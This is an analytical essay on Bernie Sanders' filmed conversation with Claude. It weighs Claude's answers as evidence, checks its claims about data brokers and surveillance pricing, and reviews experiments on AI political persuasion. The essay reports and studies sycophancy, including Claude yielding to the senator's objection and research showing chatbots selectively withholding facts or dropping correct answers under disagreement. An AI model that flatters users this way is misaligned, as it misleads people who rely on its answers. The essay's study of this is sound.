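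But a loudspeaker's announcement doesn't depend on the travelers, whereas Claude's output depends on who is asking and how, as well as on its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more skeptical for a related reason, arguing that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". This means that the model has learned from an enormous amount of human testimony but doesn't take responsibility for an answer as a human speaker would. That testimony supports the model's answers only if the corrections people made survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns of how people talk more consistently than details of who said something, where it came from and what would count against it.

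That prediction fits the video fairly well. In the published quotations, Claude sounds like an expert witness, but it doesn't name the study, court case or investigation behind its claims.

So the second premise is weak for "companies record your location" and much stronger for "You really can't" or the praise of Sanders' focus on privacy. The more an answer consists of tone and judgment, the less the facts constrain it. This is a particular problem with apparent confessions. Cook (2026) published another one in December, in *Anthropic's Claude AI confesses it's been trained to protect Israel*, and warned in the subheading that a chatbot's seeming honesty about itself is an illusion.

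### How far should an answer move a viewer?

Some made-up numbers show why an expected answer is weak evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that alarm about data collection is justified. Suppose also that Claude, talking to Sanders, would voice alarm 95% of the time if alarm is justified and 90% of the time if it isn't. Hearing Claude voice alarm should then raise the viewer's estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

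If 200 such conversations were split evenly between a world where alarm is justified and one where it isn't, Claude would sound alarmed in 95 of the first hundred and 90 of the second. Alarm would be justified in 95 of those 185 conversations, so hearing Claude sound alarmed raises the probability that alarm is justified from 50% to about 51%.

A calm answer would have told the viewer much more, because nobody expected one. Claude stays calm in 5 of the first hundred conversations and 10 of the second, so a viewer who heard it reassure Sanders should lower their estimate from 50% to about 33%.

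The answer's value as evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which here is 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer carried no information.

Hearing many alarmed answers doesn't help much either, because they all come from the same model talking to the same senator. Whatever made the first one agreeable probably made the others agreeable too. A viewer who mistakenly counted eight of them as separate evidence, each with the same ratio, would climb to about 61%. Smith called this "confirmation by repetition", and complained that the same idea in slightly different words starts to sound like consensus.

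An answer that contradicts the questioner's known view can be much stronger evidence. Suppose Claude would give such an answer with probability 0.5 if it is correct and 0.2 if it isn't. The ratio is now 2.5, so a viewer who starts at 50% should move to about 71% (50 out of 70). This holds even though Claude would fail to give the unwelcome answer half the time when it was correct, because Claude is still noticeably more likely to contradict Sanders when he is wrong than when he is right.

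The obvious example is Claude's first answer on the moratorium, when it preferred targeted rules despite Sanders' known position. Given the numbers above, a viewer undecided between the two policies should now be about 71% confident that targeted rules are better.

Then Claude reversed itself. The reversal is the part of the exchange that helps Sanders, but it is the weakest evidence. If Claude would give way to a senator's objection with probability 0.90 when targeted rules are better and 0.95 when a moratorium is better, the viewer's confidence in targeted rules falls only from 71% to about 70%. Someone who treated Claude as a witness should therefore have finished the exchange leaning against Sanders' proposal.

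The 71% figure is probably too high. If Claude's training text ended before Sanders endorsed the moratorium, it may not have known his position on data centers, and so had less to contradict. Chatbots also tend to give measured answers to contested policy questions, so Claude might favor the middle option whatever its merits. If it would recommend targeted rules with probability 0.6 when they are better and 0.5 when they aren't, the viewer should be only about 55% confident that they are better. The first answer is still stronger evidence than the second, but not by much.

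These numbers cover only what Claude's say-so is worth. A viewer may still find Sanders' own argument about the industry's political spending convincing.

### Checking instead of trusting

The best reply to the critics is still that viewers can check an argument or a fact without trusting whoever supplied it. A witness's report loses its value if the witness would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, but a correct proof is still correct even if its author wrote it only to impress someone.

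Masnick himself treated Claude as an explainer at one point. He called its first answer on the moratorium substantive and "a perfectly reasonable policy answer," even if readers might disagree with the specifics. He could judge this without trusting Claude, so it's consistent with his view that chatbot output is worthless as policy evidence. But it means that a chatbot's answer can still be worth hearing.

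The claim about lobbying, for example, can be checked against news reports. IBTimes UK reported that in August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political action committee opposed to strict AI regulation. Meta earmarked tens of millions for another. These sums show that the spending is real, though alone they fall short of the "hundreds of millions" that Sanders mentioned and Claude repeated.

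People don't check everything, and they check some things less than others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, and a user who doesn't know how reliable it is on her subject. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to slant some answers toward what she already believes. If she checks every answer at the same rate, the best policy is to exaggerate in the other direction. No pattern of checking makes plain truthfulness the best policy. The company earns nothing directly from agreement in this model, whereas a Reddit user quoted by Aiello thought chatbots please people so that they keep paying.

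Viewers who already distrust tech companies are therefore the least likely to check Claude's answers in the video, because the answers don't surprise them. Professionals can be careless too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that an aide to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of a defense bill. Luna was unbothered and said that most staff use chatbots. Smith's worry that the people regulating AI might stop questioning its output doesn't seem far-fetched.

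Checking each fact isn't enough either, because someone can mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a chatbot receives two pieces of information each round and passes one on. In their example, one headline reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and another reports that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. Both are true, but a flattering chatbot tells a worried user only about the allergic reaction.

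The researchers measured how often a perfectly rational user became at least 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds of conversation. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this rarer but did not eliminate it, and neither did telling the user that the chatbot might be flattering her. A nine-minute video is much shorter than those conversations, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to it, but the mechanism might, because Claude's list of data could be accurate and still one-sided.

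An experiment with people found much the same problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 participants to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was simply that all three numbers are even. A chatbot then showed them further sequences:

| How the chatbot chose the sequences | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- |
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
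| To fit the participant's current guess | 8.4% |
| However an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose them | 5.9% |

Someone who guessed "increases by two" might be shown 8-10-12. The chatbot in the second row was told to use only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so a participant who checked each one would have found nothing wrong. Participants needed to ask for a sequence that could prove their guess wrong. Sanders might have done this by asking Claude to make the best case for the companies' use of data.

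Some evidence also favors the reply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about things like investments and public policy. Each participant first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would leave people further apart.

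Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery, discount it and use the information that remains. A viewer of the Sanders video could do the same, but it's probably harder because the flattery is aimed at somebody else and the viewer can't ask a follow-up question. Experience with AI also seems to matter, since the effect was about 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and only 0.07 among the rest. A senator's video surely reaches plenty of people who use AI less than weekly.

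### Does Claude have a view to distort?

So far, both sides have assumed that Claude has an underlying answer, which pressure from Sanders may have changed. *The Unfalsifiability Engine* (2026), an essay on the Russian literary site proza.ru, disputes that assumption. It accepts that Claude flattered Sanders but calls this the "shallow layer" of the problem. It claims the deeper problem is that there is often "no such standing position to reveal".

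The essay's main example is the moratorium. Claude made a coherent case for one, but a model could make an equally coherent case that computing power is the strategic resource of the century and that pausing alone would give an advantage to a rival who won't pause. The essay makes the same point about lobbying. Sanders treats the companies' spending as a sign of guilt, but someone could also accuse them of spending too little and leaving legislators ignorant about the technology. On this account, the model's answer reflects whichever view the question supplies, regardless of which is right.

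But being able to argue either side doesn't show that a speaker has no view. A good lawyer can do it and still have an opinion about the case. One way to test for a view is to ask the model the question neutrally many times, and then with hints in each direction. If the neutral answers cluster and the hinted ones move away from the cluster, the model has a view that the hints can distort. The essay recommends a similar test, the "perspective flip", and says that the conclusion does move, but it reports no trials. Movement alone wouldn't show that the model has no view, since people with real opinions also give way under pressure.

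On factual questions the essay is probably wrong. Batista and Griffiths summarize earlier research in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after a user disagreed, which means the models had first answered correctly. They also cite work that found late stages of a model's processing overriding its factual knowledge in favor of agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together and made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. If the question's framing decided everything, the chatbot should have driven them further apart.

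The essay is more plausible about policy, because people disagree about data centers in the training text and a model has no agreed answer to learn. Even so, Claude began by preferring targeted rules when the question leaned the other way, which looks like a weak default. It might also have been chance, because Claude's wording varies from run to run and the public has seen only one run.

The word "unfalsifiable" is wrong in any case. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on what it says, even if the speaker would have argued the opposite the day before. Claude told Sanders that safeguards wouldn't happen without the pressure of a moratorium, and Congress could disprove that by passing some without that pressure. The essay also says that such a system can't be "cross-examined into contradiction", but Claude called its own first answer naive after one follow-up from Sanders.

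Claude would have sounded alarmed whether or not alarm was justified, both if it shifted an existing view toward Sanders and if it had no view to begin with. So this dispute makes little difference to a viewer deciding how much weight to give Claude's alarm, but it matters more to someone planning a better interview. If Claude has a default answer on data centers, asking neutral questions repeatedly could reveal it. If it has none, no wording will help, and the interviewer would do better to ask for the strongest arguments on each side than to ask what Claude thinks.

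## Is Claude's account of data collection accurate?

Government documents confirm that most of what Claude told Sanders about data collection is true of some companies. Much less public evidence supports its claim about prices. Its claim that AI companies' entire business model rests on personal data is fairly accurate for some of them but wrong for Anthropic.

### What companies record

A January 2025 study of pricing and marketing software by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is a good check on Claude's list of what companies record, from browsing history to pauses on a web page. The staff used internal documents from six companies that sell such software or advise on it, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC, 2025).

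According to those documents, the software can record where shoppers are, what they buy and look at, how far they scroll, whether they highlight a product's name with the mouse, and how quickly they leave a page after following a link in an email. So Claude's example of pausing on a web page is realistic. In one of the study's hypothetical examples, a betting website detects that a visitor is lingering on the homepage and shows a pop-up of popular sporting events.

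Some of these tools merge records from several places into a single profile, link it to an email address or browser cookie, and keep adding to it. The records can come from loyalty programs, booking systems, customer-support lines and data brokers. But the staff also noted that stores using these tools often supply their own customer data. A profile may therefore contain little more than one store's records of that customer, rather than data from the "thousands of sources" in Claude's answer.

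However, Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the supermarket chain Kroger tracks what its shoppers buy and sells the data to other companies for targeted advertising.

### From a phone game to an advertiser

Suppose a woman opens a free game in the waiting room of a pregnancy center, having once allowed the game to use her location. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes its case against Mobilewalla, a data broker based in Georgia, in enough detail to work out what could happen next:

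1. The game has space for an ad. Software inside it offers the space in an online auction, and sends along the time, her coordinates and her phone's advertising ID (a code that lets advertisers recognize the phone).
2. The auction passes these details to many companies so that they can decide how much to bid. The winner's ad appears on her screen.
3. A data broker among the bidders keeps the details. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla did this even when it lost the auction.
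4. The broker draws a boundary on a map around the pregnancy center, finds every advertising ID that has appeared inside it, and puts hers on a list of pregnant women.
5. A company that makes baby products buys the list and bids for ad space whenever one of those IDs turns up in a later auction.

Her name appears nowhere in this process, but she could still be identified. The FTC said that Mobilewalla also bought phone numbers, which can identify the owner of an advertising ID. A phone's location at night also usually shows where its owner lives.

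Mobilewalla settled, so no court tested these allegations. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla's other lists included Hispanic churchgoers, and the company had tried to identify people organizing unions. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, cited an estimate that ad auctions broadcast what an American is doing online 747 times a day on average, or once every 30 seconds of time spent online. Those figures imply about six hours online a day, so the estimate is at least plausible.

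Other evidence comes from files that hackers stole from another location broker, Gravy Analytics, and published in January 2025. Schneier on Security's *Apps That Are Spying on Your Location* (2025) relayed reports that the files named thousands of apps, including Candy Crush, Tinder, pregnancy trackers and prayer apps. Tim Shott, interviewed in Malwarebytes' *How ads weirdly know your screen brightness, headphone jack use, and location* (2025), found at least three of the listed apps on his iPhone. In *Everyone knows your location*, he described trying to track himself down from outside, and he found his phone sending out its location. Pixel Envy's *Everyone Knows Your Location* explained that he couldn't complete the last step because the data cost too much for an ordinary person to buy. He examined the traffic from a single game instead.

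Claude told Sanders that companies feed all this data into AI systems. Some do, and the FTC staff said machine learning had made more detailed targeting possible. But finding every phone that entered a particular building requires only a map and a database, not AI. Much of what Claude described would happen without AI, and Sanders' opening question about the information "that AI collects" obscured this.

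### What people agreed to

Claude was roughly right that most Americans agree to terms of service without reading them. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading a privacy policy.

Reading an app's terms might not help much, because developers can't warn users about data collection they don't know about. Schneier on Security noted that advertising software probably collected much of the location data in the Gravy Analytics files without even the app developers knowing.

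Brokers are supposed to make sure that somebody obtained consent. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla typically sent a new supplier a questionnaire and looked at the disclosures in three to five apps, although some suppliers drew on thousands, and that it didn't check later whether the disclosures had changed. The FTC made a more serious allegation against Gravy Analytics, that it kept using people's location data after learning that they hadn't given informed consent. Claude's complaint was, if anything, too mild, since it implied that a more careful reader would have known what was happening.

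### Do profiles set the prices people see?

Companies certainly use profiles to choose ads, as Claude said. This is standard practice in online advertising, and social media companies openly say they rank posts by what each user has looked at before. It's much harder to show that sellers use profiles to set prices.

The January 2025 FTC study mostly describes what surveillance pricing software could do, though it is often cited as proof that the practice exists. One of its aims was to learn which industries, "if any," were using these tools. Some of the six companies objected that their products didn't set individual prices. All the examples are hypothetical because the FTC has to protect business secrets when it publishes such a study. Khan went further than her staff when she said in the FTC press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices.

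The examples are still useful because they show how a seller could get some people to pay more without changing the listed price. A pharmacy could send discount codes to people who might shop elsewhere, but not to regular customers it expects to buy anyway. The regulars would then pay more for the same medicine. Or a store could put its more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results for someone it has identified as a new parent. Everyone would pay the same price for each thermometer, so this isn't surveillance pricing in the strict sense, but the new parent would probably spend more.

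The companies in the study had at least 250 clients between them, and several said their tools raised revenue by 2% to 5%. Some of the tools set one price for a whole store or group of stores without using data about individuals, so neither figure shows how common surveillance pricing is.

The best public experiment concerns Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), volunteers added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 participants, 193 sent usable data. About 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the gap between lowest and highest averaged 13%.

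Different people saw different prices for the same product, as Claude said. But the researchers found no statistically meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. Instacart replied that it had assigned shoppers to prices at random, to learn how sensitive customers in general were to the price of an item. The results fit that explanation well. Five tests with only 193 people in total can't rule out a small effect of personal data, but they provide no evidence of one.

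Random assignment also undermines the experiment's most quoted figure, the $1,200 a year that price differences could cost a family. The researchers took the $17,424 that Instacart says a family of four spends on groceries in a year and multiplied it by 7%, the average variation in the total for a whole cart. But the result is the gap between a family that always gets the lowest total and one that always gets the highest. If prices are random, most families will get some of each and end up near the middle. Instacart had some justification for calling the figure "wildly misleading".

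Instacart's denial covered item prices, but according to Groundwork Collaborative, the company also lets stores target special offers at particular customers, for instance based on how close they are to a competing store. As in the pharmacy example, customers who don't get an offer pay more. Instacart stopped the price tests in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) quoted it as saying that the tests had left some people questioning the prices they saw.

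There is better evidence that sellers use location data. Smalley described a reporter in San Francisco who changed his browser's apparent location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest were offered the same New York hotel rooms for less. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a California lawsuit alleging that it showed customers different prices in the parking lot and in the store. The public evidence that sellers use anything closer to the detailed profiles Claude described is mostly allegations. New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a ride-share company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

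Much better evidence may come from a new inquiry into personalized pricing, which the FTC (2026) announced on 28 October 2026. This time it is questioning companies that sell to the public: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026). They have 45 days from receiving their orders to explain how they set prices, so most of the answers should arrive in mid-December. Concern about the practice has also crossed party lines. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair who opened this inquiry, had dissented when the FTC released the earlier study under Khan, a Democrat.

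Legislators have acted without waiting for the results. In 2025, New York began requiring sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In April 2026, Maryland banned food stores and delivery services from using personal data to charge people more. Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues (2026), in *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*, called the law the first of its kind. New Jersey, Connecticut and Seattle followed. New York's city council passed a ban in November by 44 votes to 5. A similar state bill had been waiting for the governor's signature since June.

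Such laws typically exempt loyalty programs and discounts that are open to everyone, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*. The exemptions are understandable because people like discounts, but a store could make up much of the difference by raising its standard price and giving more loyalty rewards. The bans are also weak evidence of how widespread surveillance pricing is, because lawmakers are acting despite limited public evidence, as Smalley noted.

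Claude was therefore right that people can see different prices for the same product. It had less basis for saying that detailed personal profiles are the reason. A more careful answer would have been that companies sell tools for setting prices from such profiles and that some sellers probably use them.

### The government as a customer

In the published quotations, Claude mentioned governments only briefly, as holders of detailed profiles alongside companies, though it could have said much more. On 18 March 2026, the day before Sanders posted his video, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data, and Patel would not. FedScoop (2026) quoted him as saying under oath, "We do purchase commercially available information", which he described as lawful.

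Most reports treated this as confirmation that the FBI buys location data. Patel didn't use the word "location" in that reply, but he was answering a question about location data and didn't deny buying it. The Washington Times (2026) noted that his testimony reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023.

Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, police have generally needed a warrant to get someone's location history from a phone company, but they can buy similar records from a data broker without one. Wyden called such purchases an "outrageous end run" around the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. According to TechSpot, he said AI makes them more dangerous by combing through so much private information. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended the purchases.

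Uren (2026) argued in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* that government abuse of purchased data used to be a theoretical risk and now feels more immediate. The FTC's action against Gravy Analytics only partly addresses this risk. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to law enforcement, and The Record reported that the order against both companies makes an exception for limited national security and law enforcement needs.

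### Data brokers, advertising platforms and AI companies

Techdirt's Mike Masnick objected that Sanders and Claude talked about three industries as though they were one. He wrote that Claude's description of tracking fits data brokers, advertising technology companies and some social media companies, but not Anthropic. He thought this mattered for policy because each industry would need different rules.

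| Kind of company | What its customers pay for | What it does with personal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data broker, such as Mobilewalla | Data about people, or lists of them | Gathers it from apps, auctions and other brokers, then sells it |
| Advertising platform, such as Meta | Showing ads to chosen groups of users | Builds profiles from users' activity and sells access to the users |
| AI company, such as Anthropic | Subscriptions and use of the model through an API | Uses it to answer requests, and trains new models on some users' chats |

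One way to test Claude's claim about AI companies' "entire business model" is to ask what each company could still sell without using data about individuals. Mobilewalla would have almost nothing to sell. Meta could still sell ads, but it would have to match them to the content on the screen instead of the user, and advertisers would probably pay much less. Anthropic could still charge for Claude, although it would lose a useful source of training material.

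That makes Claude's statement false about the company that built it. In a looser sense, every large language model depends on personal data, because its training text includes things people have written about themselves and each other. *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* noted that Meta, for example, trained its AI on public Instagram posts and didn't have to notify users in the United States. But Sanders had asked about companies that make money from people's personal information, and most viewers would have taken Claude to mean something like selling it.

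AI companies have their own privacy problem, as Masnick acknowledged. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their debts, and the companies keep much of this. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train its models on consumers' chats. It then changed its terms and asked people on its free, Pro and Max plans for permission to do so. The permission was on by default, and if they left it on, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not affect business customers or developers using the API. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without looking closely agreed to both the training and the longer retention, which is the kind of consent Claude criticized in the video.

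*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The study can't show how much of this each company does, because a privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to do. Even so, chats would have been a good answer to Sanders' question about the information AI collects, but Claude never mentions them in the published quotations.

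AI companies are also less distinct from advertising platforms than Masnick's objection suggests. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the ads and posts they see. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest plans, and said it would not sell their data to advertisers. Anthropic promised that same month to keep Claude free of ads. So when Sanders made his video, "AI companies profit from your personal data" was true of Meta, beginning to be true of OpenAI, and a poor description of Anthropic.

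A company can change its policy on ads much faster than Congress can pass a law, so it's reasonable to want legal protection even from companies that currently behave well. This argument is better than the one Claude gave because it doesn't assume that Anthropic already makes its money from personal data.

### Could one law cover all three?

Arianity, the Techdirt commenter who defended Claude's vagueness, added that Techdirt doesn't usually separate these industries either when it discusses comprehensive privacy laws. A single rule could cover several of them. For example, a law could let a company use personal data only for the service a person asked for, unless that person explicitly agrees to something else. A game could then use a player's location to find nearby opponents, but a broker couldn't keep it. Meta would need permission to build an advertising profile, and Anthropic would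 need permission to train on a chat.

Masnick's distinctions would also matter in enforcing the law. People can ask Meta or Anthropic to delete their data because they know they use those companies' products. Most have never heard of data brokers such as Mobilewalla, so a right to deletion is of little use against them without something like a public register. Deletion is also harder for some companies than others. A broker can delete a row from a database, but an AI company can't easily remove one person's chats from a trained model. One law could set the same principles for everyone, but it would need different procedures for each industry.

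Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on its broad power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, one company at a time. Khan described the Mobilewalla case as the FTC's first over data taken from ad auctions and its fifth over location data in 28 months. The proposed order would last 20 years and require Mobilewalla to check for consent, but it would not bind other brokers.

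About 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically let people see their data, have it deleted and refuse its sale. These laws cover part of what Claude recommended to Sanders. Laws that require explicit consent before a company collects any data are much rarer. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict the sale of sensitive data such as location and biometric information. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quoted him explaining that a "categorical ban" went "a step too far".

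## Does AI profiling threaten democracy?

Claude told Sanders that campaigns can find a voter's weak spots in a profile and use AI to send a message that exploits them. In an answer quoted by IBTimes UK, it said that voters who get different messages are "living in different information worlds". This threatens elections only if campaigns can work out what troubles each voter and tailor messages to it. Those messages must also either persuade better than one good message sent to everyone or leave voters with such different pictures of reality that the election suffers.

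Campaigns can make decent guesses about voters, and AI can write the messages. But most experiments have found that tailoring a message to a person adds little to its effect, so although AI is very persuasive, this is mostly for other reasons.

### Cambridge Analytica

The Mary Sue called the Cambridge Analytica scandal a prelude to what Claude described. The firm got its data from a personality quiz on Facebook, which collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and told clients it could use such data to predict voters' personalities and choose ads to match.

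Some research supported the idea. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell found that a program could use people's Facebook likes to predict their personality scores more accurately than their friends could. The program's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgments. But a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation between people, so a campaign relying on these predictions would often misjudge individuals.

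Nobody ran an experiment on Cambridge Analytica's ads, so their effect on the election is unknown. After a long investigation, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's information commissioner, reported in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Some of its staff had doubted that its profiles were reliable. Although the company misused personal data, the scandal is poor evidence that such data can swing a vote.

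### Does a tailored message persuade better?

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in 2023 without language models. They showed political ads to a sample of Americans to learn which ads worked on whom, then used machine learning to pick an ad for each person in a new sample. When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting beat the untargeted strategies by 70% or more on average. But targeting by a single characteristic worked as well as using several, so a campaign would have had little need for detailed profiles. The advantage also depended on the policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only with targeting, but untargeted ads also moved opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

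In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Some were tailored to the reader's demographic and political details, and others were generic. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same year, Almog Simchon and colleagues found that ads matched to a reader's personality did somewhat better than ads that weren't, and that a language model could produce the matched ads in bulk. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of microtargeting in all these studies as modest.

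The largest test so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement. The researchers gave some of the chatbots the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. Others had also been trained on such information, along with nine facts such as age and party.

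Personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points without it, Hackenburg and colleagues found, or about 5%. Other changes mattered much more:

| Change to the chatbot | Percentage points added |
| --- | --- |
| Personalize its arguments | 0.43 |
| Train it with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Tell it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Let it hold a conversation instead of showing one written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
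| Use a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

These gains come from different comparisons and can't simply be added up, but personalization is clearly the smallest.

Studies disagree on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies in which microtargeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Petrova (2026) reported on another experiment in which highly customized messages did no better than a single basic argument.

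Personalization may still matter, for two reasons. The experiments gave the models much less information than a data broker has, and nobody seems to have tested them with years of purchase and location records. The "non-personalized" conversations were also somewhat personal already, because a chatbot learns about people as they talk and can discuss rent with someone who says rent worries them. This may be why the extra information added so little. It also makes a profile less useful to a campaign, since its chatbot can ask people about themselves.

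### AI is persuasive anyway

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots' ability to persuade more than 2,300 American voters. A conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost. Among skeptics, support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs rose by nearly 15 points. Preventing the chatbots from using facts and evidence cut their persuasive power by more than half, PsyPost reported. Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in real campaigns.

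Newer models are also more persuasive than ordinary campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. In one comparison, a short video of a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while chatbots raised it by 20.3. Claude models were the most persuasive of those they tested.

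AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, tried to change people's minds by text. AI beat them by 4.6 points. It replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54. When the researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human length and speed, the two sides tied.

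An AI model that gives more information may be less accurate. In the *Levers* study, 62% of claims by a recent version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was prompted to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. The errors seem to have been a byproduct of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

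The experiments suggest that AI persuades people mostly by giving them a lot of reasons, some false, and that it would do nearly as well with someone it knew nothing about. So Claude was probably wrong in an important way when it described AI finding a person's secret weakness and exploiting it.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot. To find out how much this matters, Velez and colleagues built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This continued for eight weeks.

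The secret persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, a change indistinguishable from zero. In another group, whose chatbots had not been told to persuade people secretly, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. The researchers had chosen a topic that fits into conversations about jobs and money, and later added app features that encouraged such conversations, but 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group still never saw the policy mentioned. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings saw more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a real argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend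 it.

This is fairly reassuring about a company that wants to influence its users quietly. However, the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and the company could train a model specifically to persuade. A campaign is different because it can start the conversation and argue openly.

### From percentage points to votes

In Wisconsin's Supreme Court race in the spring of 2026, a Democratic-aligned group hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters. Deseret News (2026) reported that the texts led to more than 10,000 conversations with the company's AI in under three weeks, so about 1% of the recipients talked to it.

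Suppose a campaign does the same in a close statewide race, and each conversation works as well as those in Lin's experiment. Assume that a four-point shift on the 100-point scale means 4 voters in every 100 switch candidates, that everyone who talks to the AI votes, and that the other side doesn't respond.

1. Of the 10,000 people who talk to the AI, 4% switch, which is 400 voters.
2. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 800.
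3. If the conversations take place a month before the election, much of the effect will wear off. About 40% of it remained after a month in the *Levers* study, which would leave a change of 320.
4. Personalization supplied about 5% of the effect in that study, so the profiles account for roughly 15 of those 320 votes.

George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, which gave him the presidency. A change of 800 votes in the margin could have reversed that result, but a change of 320 could not.

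These assumptions mostly favor the campaign. People who reply to a campaign's texts probably like the candidate already, and rating a candidate more warmly often won't change someone's vote. But AI could also change what people do more than it changes their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behavior.

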